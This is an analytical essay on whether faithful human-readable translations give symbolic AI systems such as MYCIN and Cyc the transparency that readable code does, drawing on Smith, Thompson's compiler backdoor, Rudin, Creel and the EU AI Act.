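# Readable code or a faithful translation: what transparency requires of symbolic AI

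## What does a symbolic system store, and what do people read?

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program stores knowledge as explicit statements and derives new ones from them by fixed rules. It dominated the field until about the end of the 1980s and survives in proof-checking software, the rule engines of banks and tax offices, and large databases of general facts. The computer stores each statement as a data structure, and another program generates the on-screen text from that structure. People often consider these systems transparent because they can read the explicit rules, but they are reading the generated text rather than the stored structure. Whether an accurate text of this kind gives people as much transparency as code that someone wrote for them to read depends on how the two forms relate.

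### Symbols, rules and an inference engine

A symbol is a physical pattern that a machine can store, copy and compare. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon described a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions, each made of symbols, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. A symbol can be a number instead of a word, and what it may stand for isn't fixed in advance.

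An expert system is a symbolic program that gives specialist advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which derives conclusions from them. Suppose the knowledge base holds two rules, that an animal with feathers is a bird and that a bird lays eggs. Given a feathered animal, the engine can run forwards, concluding that the animal is a bird and then that it lays eggs. It can also run backwards, starting from the question of whether an animal lays eggs, then checking whether it is a bird, and finally prompting the user to say whether it has feathers.

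In memory, the feathers rule might be a tree of numbers:

```
12
├── 40
│   ├── 3
│   └── 77
└── 41
    ├── 3
    └── 78
```

A separate list pairs each number with a name: 12 with IF, 40 with HAS, 41 with IS, 3 with x, 77 with FEATHERS and 78 with BIRD. The engine doesn't use this list while it reasons, since it only checks whether one number matches another. The names are labels for human readers, who can use them to write the same rule as a line of formal text, `(IF (HAS x FEATHERS) (IS x BIRD))`, or as the English sentence "If something has feathers, it is a bird."

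Several kinds of program convert a rule from one form to another. A parser splits the line of formal text at the brackets and spaces, looks up the number for each name and builds the tree. A printer walks the tree from the top, looks up the name for each number and writes out the line. It can also write English if someone has given it sentence patterns for IF, HAS and IS. A compiler turns the rule into instructions that the processor can run directly, roughly "fetch the animal's covering; if it equals 77, record 78 as its class", and nothing in those instructions marks them as a rule about birds. A decompiler reconstructs program text from the instructions that would behave the same way. The instructions usually no longer contain the names, so the decompiler generates its own, as in `if (a1 == 77) a2 = 78`.

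Lisp, the programming language of most early AI research, makes the gap between text and structure unusually clear. In other languages an expression is only text, but in Lisp, according to SXEmacs' *Printed Representation and Read Syntax*, it is primarily an object in memory and only secondarily text. Printing an object and reading the text back typically yields an equal object, according to LispWorks' *Overview of The Lisp Printer* (1996). This round trip can fail or lose information. Lisp's parser, called the reader, cannot process the printed form of compiled code, and *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* adds that the reader accepts comments, which the printer never writes. If a programmer writes a comment beside the feathers rule saying that it applies to living animals and not to hats, the comment never reaches the tree, so no printer can restore it.

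### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It worked mostly backwards from its goal, and it prompted the physician for a fact when no rule could supply it. Each fact carried a certainty factor, a number between -1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

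van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one rule, RULE036, both in Lisp and in the English that the program generated from it. Clause by clause, the two match up like this:

| Lisp | Generated English |
|---|---|
| `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD)` | The morphology of the organism is rod |
| `(SAME CNTXT AIR ANAEROBIC)` | The aerobicity of the organism is anaerobic |
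| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY BACTEROIDES TALLY .6)` | There is suggestive evidence (.6) that the identity of the organism is bacteroides |

A function named `$AND` joins the three conditions, and the last line is the conclusion. CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering. A microbiologist would simply say that a rod-shaped bacterium may well be a *Bacteroides* if it is negative on Gram's dye test and grows without oxygen. Strictly, even the left-hand column is a printout, because MYCIN's memory held linked cells that a printer turned into brackets and capitals.

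MYCIN stored each rule as a Lisp list and applied it by running it as code. It could also examine the same list as data, for instance to find every rule that bears on blood cultures, or to discard a rule when one of its conditions was already false. It generated the English version of a rule by examining the list in this way. Because the English came from the same list that the system ran, it had an advantage over a handwritten manual, which can go out of date when a programmer changes a rule and forgets to update the manual.

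The wording, however, came from people. The programmers gave every function, parameter and table a property named TRANS, which held a fragment of English with gaps in it. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through the condition `(GRID (VAL CNTXT PORTAL) PATH-FLORA)`, which looks up the bacteria that usually enter the body by a given route. Three of its fragments are:

```
GRID         (THE (2) ASSOCIATED WITH (1) IS KNOWN)
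PORTAL       (THE PORTAL OF ENTRY OF *)
PATH-FLORA   (LIST OF LIKELY PATHOGENS)
```

The translator works from the inside out. PORTAL is a property of organisms, so CNTXT becomes "the organism". The pattern for VAL puts that phrase in place of PORTAL's asterisk, which gives "the portal of entry of the organism". The translator then completes the sentence by putting this phrase in gap 1 of GRID's pattern and PATH-FLORA's fragment in gap 2. GRID's pattern also turns a similar condition about bacterial classes into "The list of members associated with the class of the organism is known."

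Some cases needed extra code. The standard pattern would have reported a fever as "THE FEBRILE OF PATIENT-1 IS YES", so the programmers suppressed the YES and gave such parameters their own pattern. When a conclusion had a negative certainty factor, the translator had to find the verb and negate it. It described the strength of a conclusion with a stock phrase: "strongly suggestive evidence" from .8 upwards, "suggestive" from .4 to .8, and "weakly suggestive" below that. It also printed the number, so the reader lost little information.

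The English translation loses more of the meaning in a rule's conditions. It renders the Lisp function SAME as "is", but SAME is true whenever the certainty exceeds .2, a threshold the builders chose by experiment. SAME also returns that certainty. `$AND` takes the lowest certainty among the conditions, and the engine multiplies the rule's own factor by it. In Shortliffe's example, the certainties are 1.0 for the gram stain, .8 for the shape and .6 for the oxygen requirement. A rule with a factor of .8 then supports its conclusion at only .8 × .6 = .48, if there is no earlier evidence. A physician reading the English rule would see three unqualified statements of fact and the figure .8, but not the threshold or the multiplication.

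The patterns also covered little besides rules. MYCIN's original procedure for choosing drugs was ordinary program code. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that after many patches its logic had become too confusing to explain easily. The group replaced it with a cleaner procedure that left a trace of each decision, and a separate program turned those traces into explanations for the physician.

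### Text first or structure first

A medical expert would normally state a piece of knowledge for MYCIN in English, and a programmer would turn it into a Lisp rule for the machine to load. That Lisp was readable code, meaning text that people wrote to be read and from which the running system is built, though its readers were programmers and few physicians could have followed it. The data structures that the machine stored and computed with were the internal representation. The English that physicians saw was a rendering, a human-readable text that the translation layer, MYCIN's TRANS machinery, produced from the internal representation.

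One of Shortliffe's rules was translated from English into Lisp and back into English. In the expert's version, an organism is probably one of the usual bacteria for its route of entry "so long as there is no disagreement" on stain, shape or oxygen. In the generated English, which Shortliffe calls somewhat stilted, the organism and the candidates must "agree" on those properties. The two versions differ when a laboratory result is missing. If the gram stain is unknown, there is no disagreement on it, so the expert's sentence seems to allow the candidate. The Lisp function, as Shortliffe defines it, requires a positive match on every property and would reject the candidate. The generated English therefore describes what MYCIN did more accurately than the expert's sentence, so the wording a person wrote before the program existed is not necessarily the more accurate one.

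Most software is text-first. Programmers write source code, a compiler builds the running program from it, and the source remains the document that people read, correct and argue about. Hand-built knowledge bases also start as text. One of them is Cyc, a very large store of everyday knowledge that keeps its statements in both a readable and an internal form.

Decompiled programs belong on the other side, because although their source code once existed, whoever has only the machine code must work backwards from it. Symbolic structures that a program learns from data are a clearer case, because no one ever wrote them. A program that learns decision trees, for example, takes a table of past cases and tries each column and each cut-off value. It keeps the split that best separates the outcomes, then repeats this within each resulting group. It stores a set of records such as "column 4, cut-off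 37.8, go to record 9 or record 12". A program can print this as "if the temperature is above 37.8", but only because the original table had a heading for column 4. Some learning programs also invent intermediate symbols that make their rules shorter. These symbols have no headings, so a person or another program has to name them. Learned rules also have no author who could explain what they were for, and no earlier text to compare the rendering with.

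### Smith's hypothesis

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) stated an assumption that he thought most AI researchers shared, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any machine that behaves intelligently will contain structures that meet two conditions. Outside observers "naturally take" these structures to state what the machine knows, and the structures, whatever anyone takes them to mean, play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge. For example, if a program knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, it should contain an item that we read as that statement and that helps cause its answers to questions about dinosaurs.

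Smith saw no reason to believe that all knowing must work this way, and he doubted even that someone could build a machine that knows things this way. But this is almost literally how engineers built expert systems, and Smith counted most of the expert systems of his day in this tradition. RULE036 meets both conditions because it reads as a statement about bacteria and running it changes the diagnosis.

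"Formal" in the second condition means that the machine responds only to a symbol's shape. Smith remarks that a Lisp interpreter returns 5 for `(+ 2 3)` with no access to the fact that the numeral 2 stands for the number two. A structure's meaning to a reader is therefore separate from its effect on the machine, and Smith argued that theorists should analyse the two independently before relating them.

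A programmer could have changed the words people read in MYCIN without changing its diagnoses. If the programmer had replaced the TRANS fragment for PORTAL with "the favourite colour of", the English translation of every rule that mentions the portal of entry would have been nonsense, but MYCIN would still have reached the same diagnosis from the same answers. If the programmer had instead replaced GRAMNEG with G17 and BACTEROIDES with G52 throughout the rules, the tables and the dictionary that matched physicians' typed answers, the program would have run exactly as before. But a person who opened the rule base would have found a rule that concludes G52 from G17, and could have learned nothing about medicine from it.

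If the second system has a correct list of names and a printer that uses it, the physician sees the original English again, word for word. The stored rules still fail Smith's first condition if "naturally take" means that an observer can read them unaided, but they meet it if the observer may use a translator.

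## What is the argument that a translation is enough?

Imagine a hospital that runs the MYCIN whose rules conclude G52 from G17, with a printer that restores the original English. Someone who thinks that its physicians lack nothing could argue like this:

1. A system is transparent if people can know what it contains and does.
2. A faithful rendering states everything that the system contains and does.
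3. People can understand the rendering.

The system is therefore transparent, whatever its stored form looks like. A translation is faithful if it means to its reader what the internal expression means in the system's operation. For example, MYCIN's English would have been unfaithful if it had said there was "suggestive evidence" for a conclusion that the engine treated as certain.

### Where the argument could fail

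Not everyone uses the word "transparent" as premise 1 does. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people may mean a property of the AI system or what human beings are in a position to know. If transparency is a property of the system, a rule base full of G-numbers is opaque and no printer can change that. But it is hard to see why anyone would care about that property except for what it lets people know, since readable rules locked in a safe inform nobody.

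A more serious worry is that people may want more than knowledge. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, note that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they ask whether opening a black box would ever be sufficient. To govern a rule base, people would also need to know why each rule is sensible and have a way to correct the rules that are wrong. So premise 1 is safe only if a faithful translation can give readers those reasons and people can use it to correct the system.

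Premise 2 assumes very accurate translators. MYCIN's English translation left out the .2 threshold, and a system as large as Cyc has far more to translate. Testing the premise requires deciding when a translation counts as faithful, how anyone could check this, and what changes if the translator is a trained model instead of a set of handwritten patterns. Premise 3 is a claim about readers, so settling it requires studies of actual readers. Misleading names and size both count against it.

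The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Suppose that one hospital's screen is faithful, and that another's prints "gramneg" wherever the stored rule has the code for gram-positive. A physician at the first hospital reads the truth, but she cannot tell from the screen whether it is faithful. If she believes it, she is right by luck and does not have knowledge. The argument needs a stronger premise 2, that the rendering is faithful and its readers have good grounds for thinking so.

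### Readers of source code need a translator too

The best support for the argument is that people who read source code are not reading what the machine runs either. A compiler translates the code first, so what they know about the running program depends on how faithfully it does so.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this point with an attack of his own. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts from the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C, so that each version of the compiler comes out of the previous one. C programmers type `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the right character code. One might expect to find that code in the compiler's source. In fact the relevant line just returns `'\n'`, and the old compiler, which already contains the number, puts it into the new one. Someone who wants to add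 `\v`, for a vertical tab, must write the number out once:

```
if (c == 'v') return(11);
```

After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the line with a tidier one:

```
if (c == 'v') return('\v');
```

The number 11 is now gone from the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

Thompson hid a back door in the same way. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept his own password as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted that, so he added another change, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it. He compiled and installed this version, then restored the clean source. From then on the clean source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program, "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded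 that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust. He added that he could have done the same with an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

The gap can also open without an attacker. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005), in *WYSINWYX*, a title that abbreviates "What You See Is Not What You eXecute", point out that computers execute machine code that a compiler generated, and that people who analyse only the source can miss bugs and vulnerabilities for that reason. One of their examples is a login program that stores a password in memory and overwrites it with zeros before releasing the memory:

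```
memset(password, '\0', len);
free(password);
```

An optimising compiler removes instructions whose results the program never uses. If a program overwrites a password with zeros and never reads them, the compiler may delete the overwriting instruction and leave the password in memory. The source code still appears to erase the password, so the flaw is visible only in the compiler's output. Microsoft's engineers found a similar flaw in Windows in 2002.

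A reader can sometimes learn from the machine code what the source leaves open. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a C function that returns 1 if a variable equals 5 and 2 otherwise, but the programmer forgot to give the variable a value. From the source, a reader can conclude only that the function returns 1 or 2. But Microsoft's compiler makes room for the variable by copying a processor register into memory, and in this program the register happens to hold 5, so the function always returns 1. Their tool, CodeSurfer/x86, works from machine code alone and reconstructs the kind of structured description that one would otherwise build from source. The reconstruction may be wrong if the machine code breaks the usual conventions, for instance if a procedure overwrites its return address, and the tool reports possible violations for a person to check.

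This removes one reason for ranking readable code above a rendering, but it doesn't make any particular rendering trustworthy. In a rule system, readers of the original rule text rely on the parser, and readers of a rendering rely on the printer. Both rely on the inference engine and the compiler that built it.

The two positions still differ in how people discover errors. A faulty compiler changes what programs do, so a user may notice a crash or a wrong result, whereas a faulty printer changes only the words, as in the favourite-colour example. Readers can spot nonsense of that kind, but a plausible wrong phrase could stay in the dictionary for years. Widely used compilers also have many users to report errors, while a printer for one knowledge base may have only a handful. The comparison with source code therefore helps the argument only if someone tests the printer about as thoroughly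 as widely used compilers are tested.

Some people want the explaining part to be separate in any case. Their argument comes from the debate about neural networks, which compute with millions of numerical parameters instead of stored statements. One way to make a network intelligible is to build a hybrid in which symbolic rules organise the parameters. Another is to leave the network unchanged and build a separate, transparent system that explains its decisions by approximating its outputs. Defenders of the separate system value its flexibility and say it makes AI more like human cognition, where explaining a decision is a different activity from making it. That likeness is not entirely reassuring, since people can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. Symbolic systems have an advantage over neural networks here, because a translator can work directly from the rules, as MYCIN's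 did, instead of having to infer them from the system's outputs.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the system?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to all separate explainers. By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour, and she argues that it cannot be perfectly faithful. If it were, "the explanation would equal the original model", and people could throw the original away. Applied to translations, her argument implies that either the translation is inaccurate somewhere or the stored form is redundant.

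The dilemma depends on what "equal" means. Here are two Python programs that decide whether a year is a leap year:

```
def leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0: return True
    if year % 100 == 0: return False
    return year % 4 == 0

def f(y):
    return not y & (15 if y % 25 == 0 else 3)
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after a division, so `leap` is the calendar rule almost word for word: years divisible by 400 are leap years, other century years are not, and any other year is one if it is divisible by 4. `f` works on binary digits. The expression `y & 15` picks out the last four binary digits of the year, which are all zero exactly when the year is divisible by 16, and `y & 3` tests for divisibility by 4 in the same way. A year divisible by 25 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 16, since 25 × 16 = 400. Both programs classify 1900 as a non-leap year, `leap` because 1900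 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, and `f` because 1900 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 16. The two programs agree on every possible year.

So `leap` is a complete and correct statement of what `f` computes, and in that sense it equals `f`, but the two are different texts. Having `leap` doesn't make `f` easier to read. It doesn't make `f` redundant either, because `f` calculates one remainder where `leap` may calculate three, and someone with a billion dates to process may want to keep `f`. Rudin's conclusion follows if a model is just a function from inputs to outputs, but not if it is the particular text or data structure that a machine stores, which is what a translation translates.

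A defender of translation should offer more than `leap`, though, because it shows a reader what `f` computes but not how. A closer translation would be "If the year divides by 25, check whether it divides by 16. Otherwise, check whether it divides by 4." This follows `f` step by step, and someone who can't program can read it. MYCIN produced this kind of English by translating each rule clause by clause.

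The difference matters because of another point of Rudin's, which I think survives the leap-year example.

An explanation model can match a black box's predictions and still use completely different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could predict many of the same outcomes from race alone, and a judge who read it would get a false idea of how the original works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, though she can't confirm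 this because the model is secret.

The race-based model and the original are, strictly, different functions, because they can give different answers if a person's race changes while their age and record stay the same. The leap-year programs always give the same answers but still work differently. Agreement on past cases is therefore weak evidence that a rendering is faithful, and even agreement on all possible cases doesn't show that the rendering describes the system's steps.

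Rudin also makes a practical objection, which applies to symbolic systems too, that anyone who maintains a black box and an explainer has to troubleshoot two things instead of one. For predicting rearrest, she reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If a readable version performs as well as the unreadable one, the system's builders should explain why they don't run the readable version. The reason can be speed, as with `f`, or that the system learned its structures from data and nobody ever wrote a readable version.

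### Algorithm, code and run

How much a translation has to state depends on what people want to know. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others, and that one may be enough for a given purpose.

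A translation can supply functional transparency if it covers everything that affects the result. MYCIN's English translation fell short because it left out the threshold and the multiplication. Some systems, however, have no tidy algorithm to convey. Creel's example is the climate model, which programmers extend over many years with kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Even a clear and faithful translation of a kludge describes a step that makes no sense, so it helps the reader no more than the code does.

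Structural transparency requires a rendering that follows the steps the system takes. The English version of `f` does this, but `leap` doesn't. Readable code doesn't guarantee structural transparency either. Creel insists that being able to read code is not the same as understanding how it produces its result, and she gives an example from cosmology. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two widely used software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors.

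A translation of the stored rules can't provide run transparency by itself, because the rules don't include the case. The system has to keep a trace of what it did, as MYCIN's revised drug-selection procedure did, and a translator can then put the trace into English. Here a translation has one advantage over source code. Creel describes balloon-borne telescopes whose stored bits flip when cosmic rays hit the electronics. Suppose a flipped bit changed the 77 in the feathers rule to 76, the number for SCALES. The source file would still read FEATHERS, but a printer that worked from memory would write "If something has scales, it is a bird", and someone would notice.

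Both kinds of reader will miss some other faults. Risk scores often use prior arrests as data, and if the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias. Creel points out that nobody can find this bias by studying the algorithm or the code, because they would need to know how people collected the data. She also limits her analysis to opacity that troubles skilled users, so it doesn't address how much a physician or a loan applicant could understand of any of these texts.

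### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act contains two transparency duties that bear on the argument. Article 13 requires providers, the firms that develop high-risk systems, to make the operation of those systems transparent enough that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear and correct instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations.

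Article 86 gives individuals the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the deployer of certain high-risk systems, of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer relies on the system's output for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

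The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank's old rule engine may stay outside the Act for years. Separate rules apply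 to public authorities.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so the general date of August 2026 seems to apply. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right cannot yet be used.

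There is also no agreed technical measure yet of how much transparency is enough. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Neither article requires the stored form to be readable. A lender that kept its rules as trees of numbers could in principle satisfy Article 13 with a good translation, if its staff could interpret the results correctly. Article 86 calls for something closer to Creel's run transparency. An applicant refused a loan needs to know which rules applied to her and which of her details triggered them, and she could not learn that from a faithful printout of the whole rule base or from its source code.

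## How does a large system keep a readable and an internal form side by side?

MYCIN had a few hundred rules, stored as Lisp lists that it both ran and translated. Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge, has millions of statements, and its builders stopped trying to use one form for both purposes. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at an American research consortium, and the company Cycorp has developed it since 1995. The aim was to write down by hand the common knowledge that nobody bothers to print. Examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table isn't a table.

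### Why one language was not enough

Lenat and R. V. Guha described the design in a 1990 report on the project. People and other programs state facts and ask questions at the epistemological level, in a language close to predicate logic, a formal language built from "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". Cyc stores the facts and draws conclusions at the heuristic level, its internal representation, which consists of data structures and special-purpose programs built for speed. Cycorp's *Heuristic level* still describes this level as the way Cyc stores knowledge, and suggests "implementation level" as another name. A translator converts between the epistemological and heuristic levels.

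Yuret (1997), in *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*, traces the idea to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. A knowledge-based system has to let people state whatever they want about its subject, and it also has to reach common conclusions efficiently. These two demands usually conflict, and Yuret points out that there is no reason in principle why one language should meet both.

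Cyc's builders began with a frame language, which keeps a record for each thing with named slots, such as one for a person's last name. A program can look up a slot quickly. But Lenat found frames awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for "Every married person married someone". They were also awkward for beliefs about other people's wishes and for statements about other statements. Predicate logic, with some extensions, can express all of these, but a general procedure for reasoning in it may have to try an enormous number of combinations. For a time Cyc used frames for speed and logic for whatever frames couldn't express. According to Yuret, users no longer needed two languages once the builders properly separated the readable level from the internal one.

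Keeping the readable form short makes the speed problem worse. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations in 1995. Lenat's team entered one general statement that occupations are more or less separate, plus about a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors", instead of the million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons" that they could have entered. The shorter version is far easier to read and maintain, but answering a question about surgeons and masons now requires searching the hierarchy of occupations instead of looking up a rule.

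### One rule in two forms

Lenat and Guha illustrate the translation with a rule about last names. At the epistemological level it is:

```
(lastName x y) and (sonOf x z)  implies  (lastName z y)
```

If `(sonOf x z)` means that x has a son z, then under this rule a son has the same last name as his parent. The heuristic level stores it as:

```
(transfersThrough lastName sonOf)
```

The variables have gone, and so have "and" and "implies". What remains is a pair of predicates, which are symbols for properties or relations, and the marker `transfersThrough`. The rest of the meaning is in a program that someone wrote once for every rule of this shape:

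```
(p x y) and (q x z)  implies  (p z y)
```

Ownership follows the same pattern, since the owner of a bicycle normally owns its wheels too.

Suppose Cyc has stored that Tom's last name is Baker, that Tom has a son Ned, and that Ned has a son Jack. Someone asks for Jack's last name. A general procedure would work backwards through the rule and replace the question with two others: who has Jack as a son, and what is that person's last name? If it starts with the second question, everyone with a recorded last name is a candidate. The rule also applies to that question and produces another copy of it, so a naive procedure could continue forever. A program written for `transfersThrough` can go directly from Jack to Ned to Tom, find Baker and stop. If nobody has recorded a last name for Tom or any of his ancestors, the program stops at the earliest recorded ancestor and reports that there is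 no answer.

Someone who doesn't know what `transfersThrough` means can't understand the stored rule. But someone who does may find it easier to read than the full version, and today's Cyc users write statements of this kind themselves. Cycorp's *Glossary* calls the predicates in them rule macro predicates and gives two reasons for having them, that people can read the compact form more easily and that Cyc can reason with it more efficiently. The glossary also lists `transitiveViaArg`, which appears to do much the same job as `transfersThrough`. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, give this example:

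```
(relationExistsAll victim Event Victim-UnfortunatePerson)
```

It means that for every unfortunate victim there is an event in which that person was the victim. So an expression that suits the machine isn't always harder for people to read.

### What the translation changes

Cycorp's *Canonicalization subsystem* compares translation between the two forms to compiling and decompiling. The canonicalizer converts what people write into the stored form, and the decanonicalizer converts the stored form back. Cycorp says the canonicalizer turns any two logically equivalent sentences into the same stored sentence. It reorders parts whose order makes no difference, and in queries it replaces variables such as `?THING` with `?var0`. According to Cycorp, the decanonicalizer produces a sentence that is logically equivalent to the stored one, though it may differ from the one somebody typed.

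Cycorp's *MELD features* (1998), a guide to the formal language that the company was then offering to customers, warns about one such case. Cyc can't distinguish "if A then B" from "if not B then not A". The two are equivalent because each rules out only the situation in which A is true and B is false. Suppose an engineer enters "If the guard is open, the saw is not running" and Cyc displays "If the saw is running, the guard is closed." If "open" means "not closed", no logical content has been lost. But the second sentence looks like an observation about a well-run workshop, and a colleague who reads only that version might not realise that the engineer meant it as a safety rule.

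The translation can also merge words that people would want to keep apart. Cycorp's *Precanonicalizer* describes a first stage that expands shorthand, such as the shorthand for dates. The browser restores the date shorthand for display. The first stage also replaces both `exceptFor` and `exceptWhen` with the single internal predicate `abnormal`, although `exceptFor` exempts a particular thing from a rule and `exceptWhen` exempts cases that meet a condition. Whoever writes the printer has to decide which of the two wordings to show.

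Sometimes the translation adds symbols that the user didn't write. If a user enters the rule that every animal has a mother, Cyc creates a new function, known as a Skolem function, and rewrites the rule so that this function returns each animal's mother. The program that displays the rule has to turn the function back into "there is", or the reader will see a symbol that no person chose or defined.

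Truth values also change between the two forms. In the 1990 report, a sentence at the epistemological level was either true or false, while the heuristic level had five values, including "unknown". Cycorp's current glossary lists four values. People state separately whether a sentence is negated and whether it has exceptions, and Cyc combines the two into one stored value. The Cyc browser shows a yellow ball beside a statement that is true with exceptions and a white ball beside one that currently has no exceptions. A newcomer who doesn't know what the colors mean could think "Birds can fly" has no exceptions.

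The internal form may not store some axioms as sentences. An example is the axiom that if one event comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third. Lenat and Guha allow the heuristic level to represent axioms about time solely as a program that searches a graph. If the graph's points are events and its arrows mean "before", the program follows the arrows from one event to see whether it reaches the other. Its answers agree with the axiom, but no stored expression corresponds to it, so a printer that works through the stored expressions cannot print it. MYCIN's original drug-selection procedure posed the same problem. Someone has to keep the original sentence or write a description of the program, and update it whenever a programmer changes the search.

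Yuret's account from the 1990s would make this less of a problem. He describes Cyc as keeping two copies of its knowledge, one in the users' language and one in the various structures of the heuristic level. If so, Cyc could display the first copy without translating anything. Cycorp's definitions suggest instead that the heuristic level is the store and the decanonicalizer regenerates the text. *Cyc Architecture and API* supports this for saved knowledge bases. It says that a snapshot of Cyc's memory is already in canonical form, and that Cyc can load it vastly faster than a file of sentences it still has to translate. People write the sentences first, but a snapshot passes the internal form from one running copy of Cyc to the next.

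Outsiders can also write translators for the internal form. Cycorp used to give away a subset of the knowledge base, OpenCyc, as binary files. The documentation of vaelii, a knowledge-base program written in Clojure, describes an importer that decodes these files, resolves the references between them and recovers each statement's formula, context and strength. The importer then writes the statements to text files.

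### Would Cyc only be slower without its internal form?

Lenat and Guha claimed that without its heuristic level, Cyc would only run more slowly. If they were right, someone who read all of Cyc's sentences would know everything about its answers except how long they take.

The claim has some merit. The special-purpose programs Yuret describes depend only on the form of the axioms, and he stresses that they still perform deduction. The last-name program can't give Jack a name that the rule and the stored facts don't support. Cyc also has a general theorem prover, which could in principle take over the special-purpose programs' work.

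A slower Cyc gives the same answers only if it has unlimited time and its general procedure would eventually find everything. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team had traded completeness of inference for expressiveness and efficiency, so Cyc doesn't find every conclusion that follows from its statements. Users also set limits on each query, which Cycorp calls inference parameters, such as the time allowed, the number of answers wanted and the depth of the search.

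Suppose the only recorded last name in Jack's family belongs to an ancestor ten generations back, and a user limits the search to five applications of a rule. A general procedure would return nothing, because it would need ten applications. If the last-name program follows the whole line as a single step, it returns the name, Baker. The two versions give different results even though they have the same statements and a translator could print the same text for both.

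In that example the slower version at least gives no false answer. With rules that have exceptions, it could give one.

Cyc originally attached a numeric certainty to each statement, as MYCIN did. Lenat's team dropped the numbers because dozens of people would have been making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Most statements became true by default, and the engine collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Readers no longer face hidden arithmetic like MYCIN's, but the result now depends on which arguments the engine finds. For example, Cyc might contain the statements that birds normally fly, that penguins don't, and that Percy is a penguin. A fast search of the hierarchy would find both the argument that Percy flies, because penguins are birds, and the argument that he doesn't. If a slower search ran out of time after finding only the first, Cyc could answer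 that Percy flies. Whether it would depends on how the engine schedules its search for exceptions, which can't be determined from the statements about birds.

Some internal programs also supply facts that the stored sentences lack. Cyc runs code to compute certain functions, such as the one that gives the next whole number. It can also treat the contents of an outside database as statements in its own knowledge base. Without the code, Cyc could not give these answers, however long the user waited, unless someone wrote out the same facts as sentences. Cycorp remarks that choosing between the two levels sometimes seems to mean choosing whether to solve a problem by programming or by adding knowledge.

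I think Lenat and Guha were right about programs that only find a logical consequence faster, but wrong if they meant that Cyc's behaviour would otherwise stay the same. A translation of Cyc's sentences can accurately show what Cyc contains and still leave a reader unable to predict its answers. The second premise of the argument for translation requires both accuracy and the ability to predict answers.

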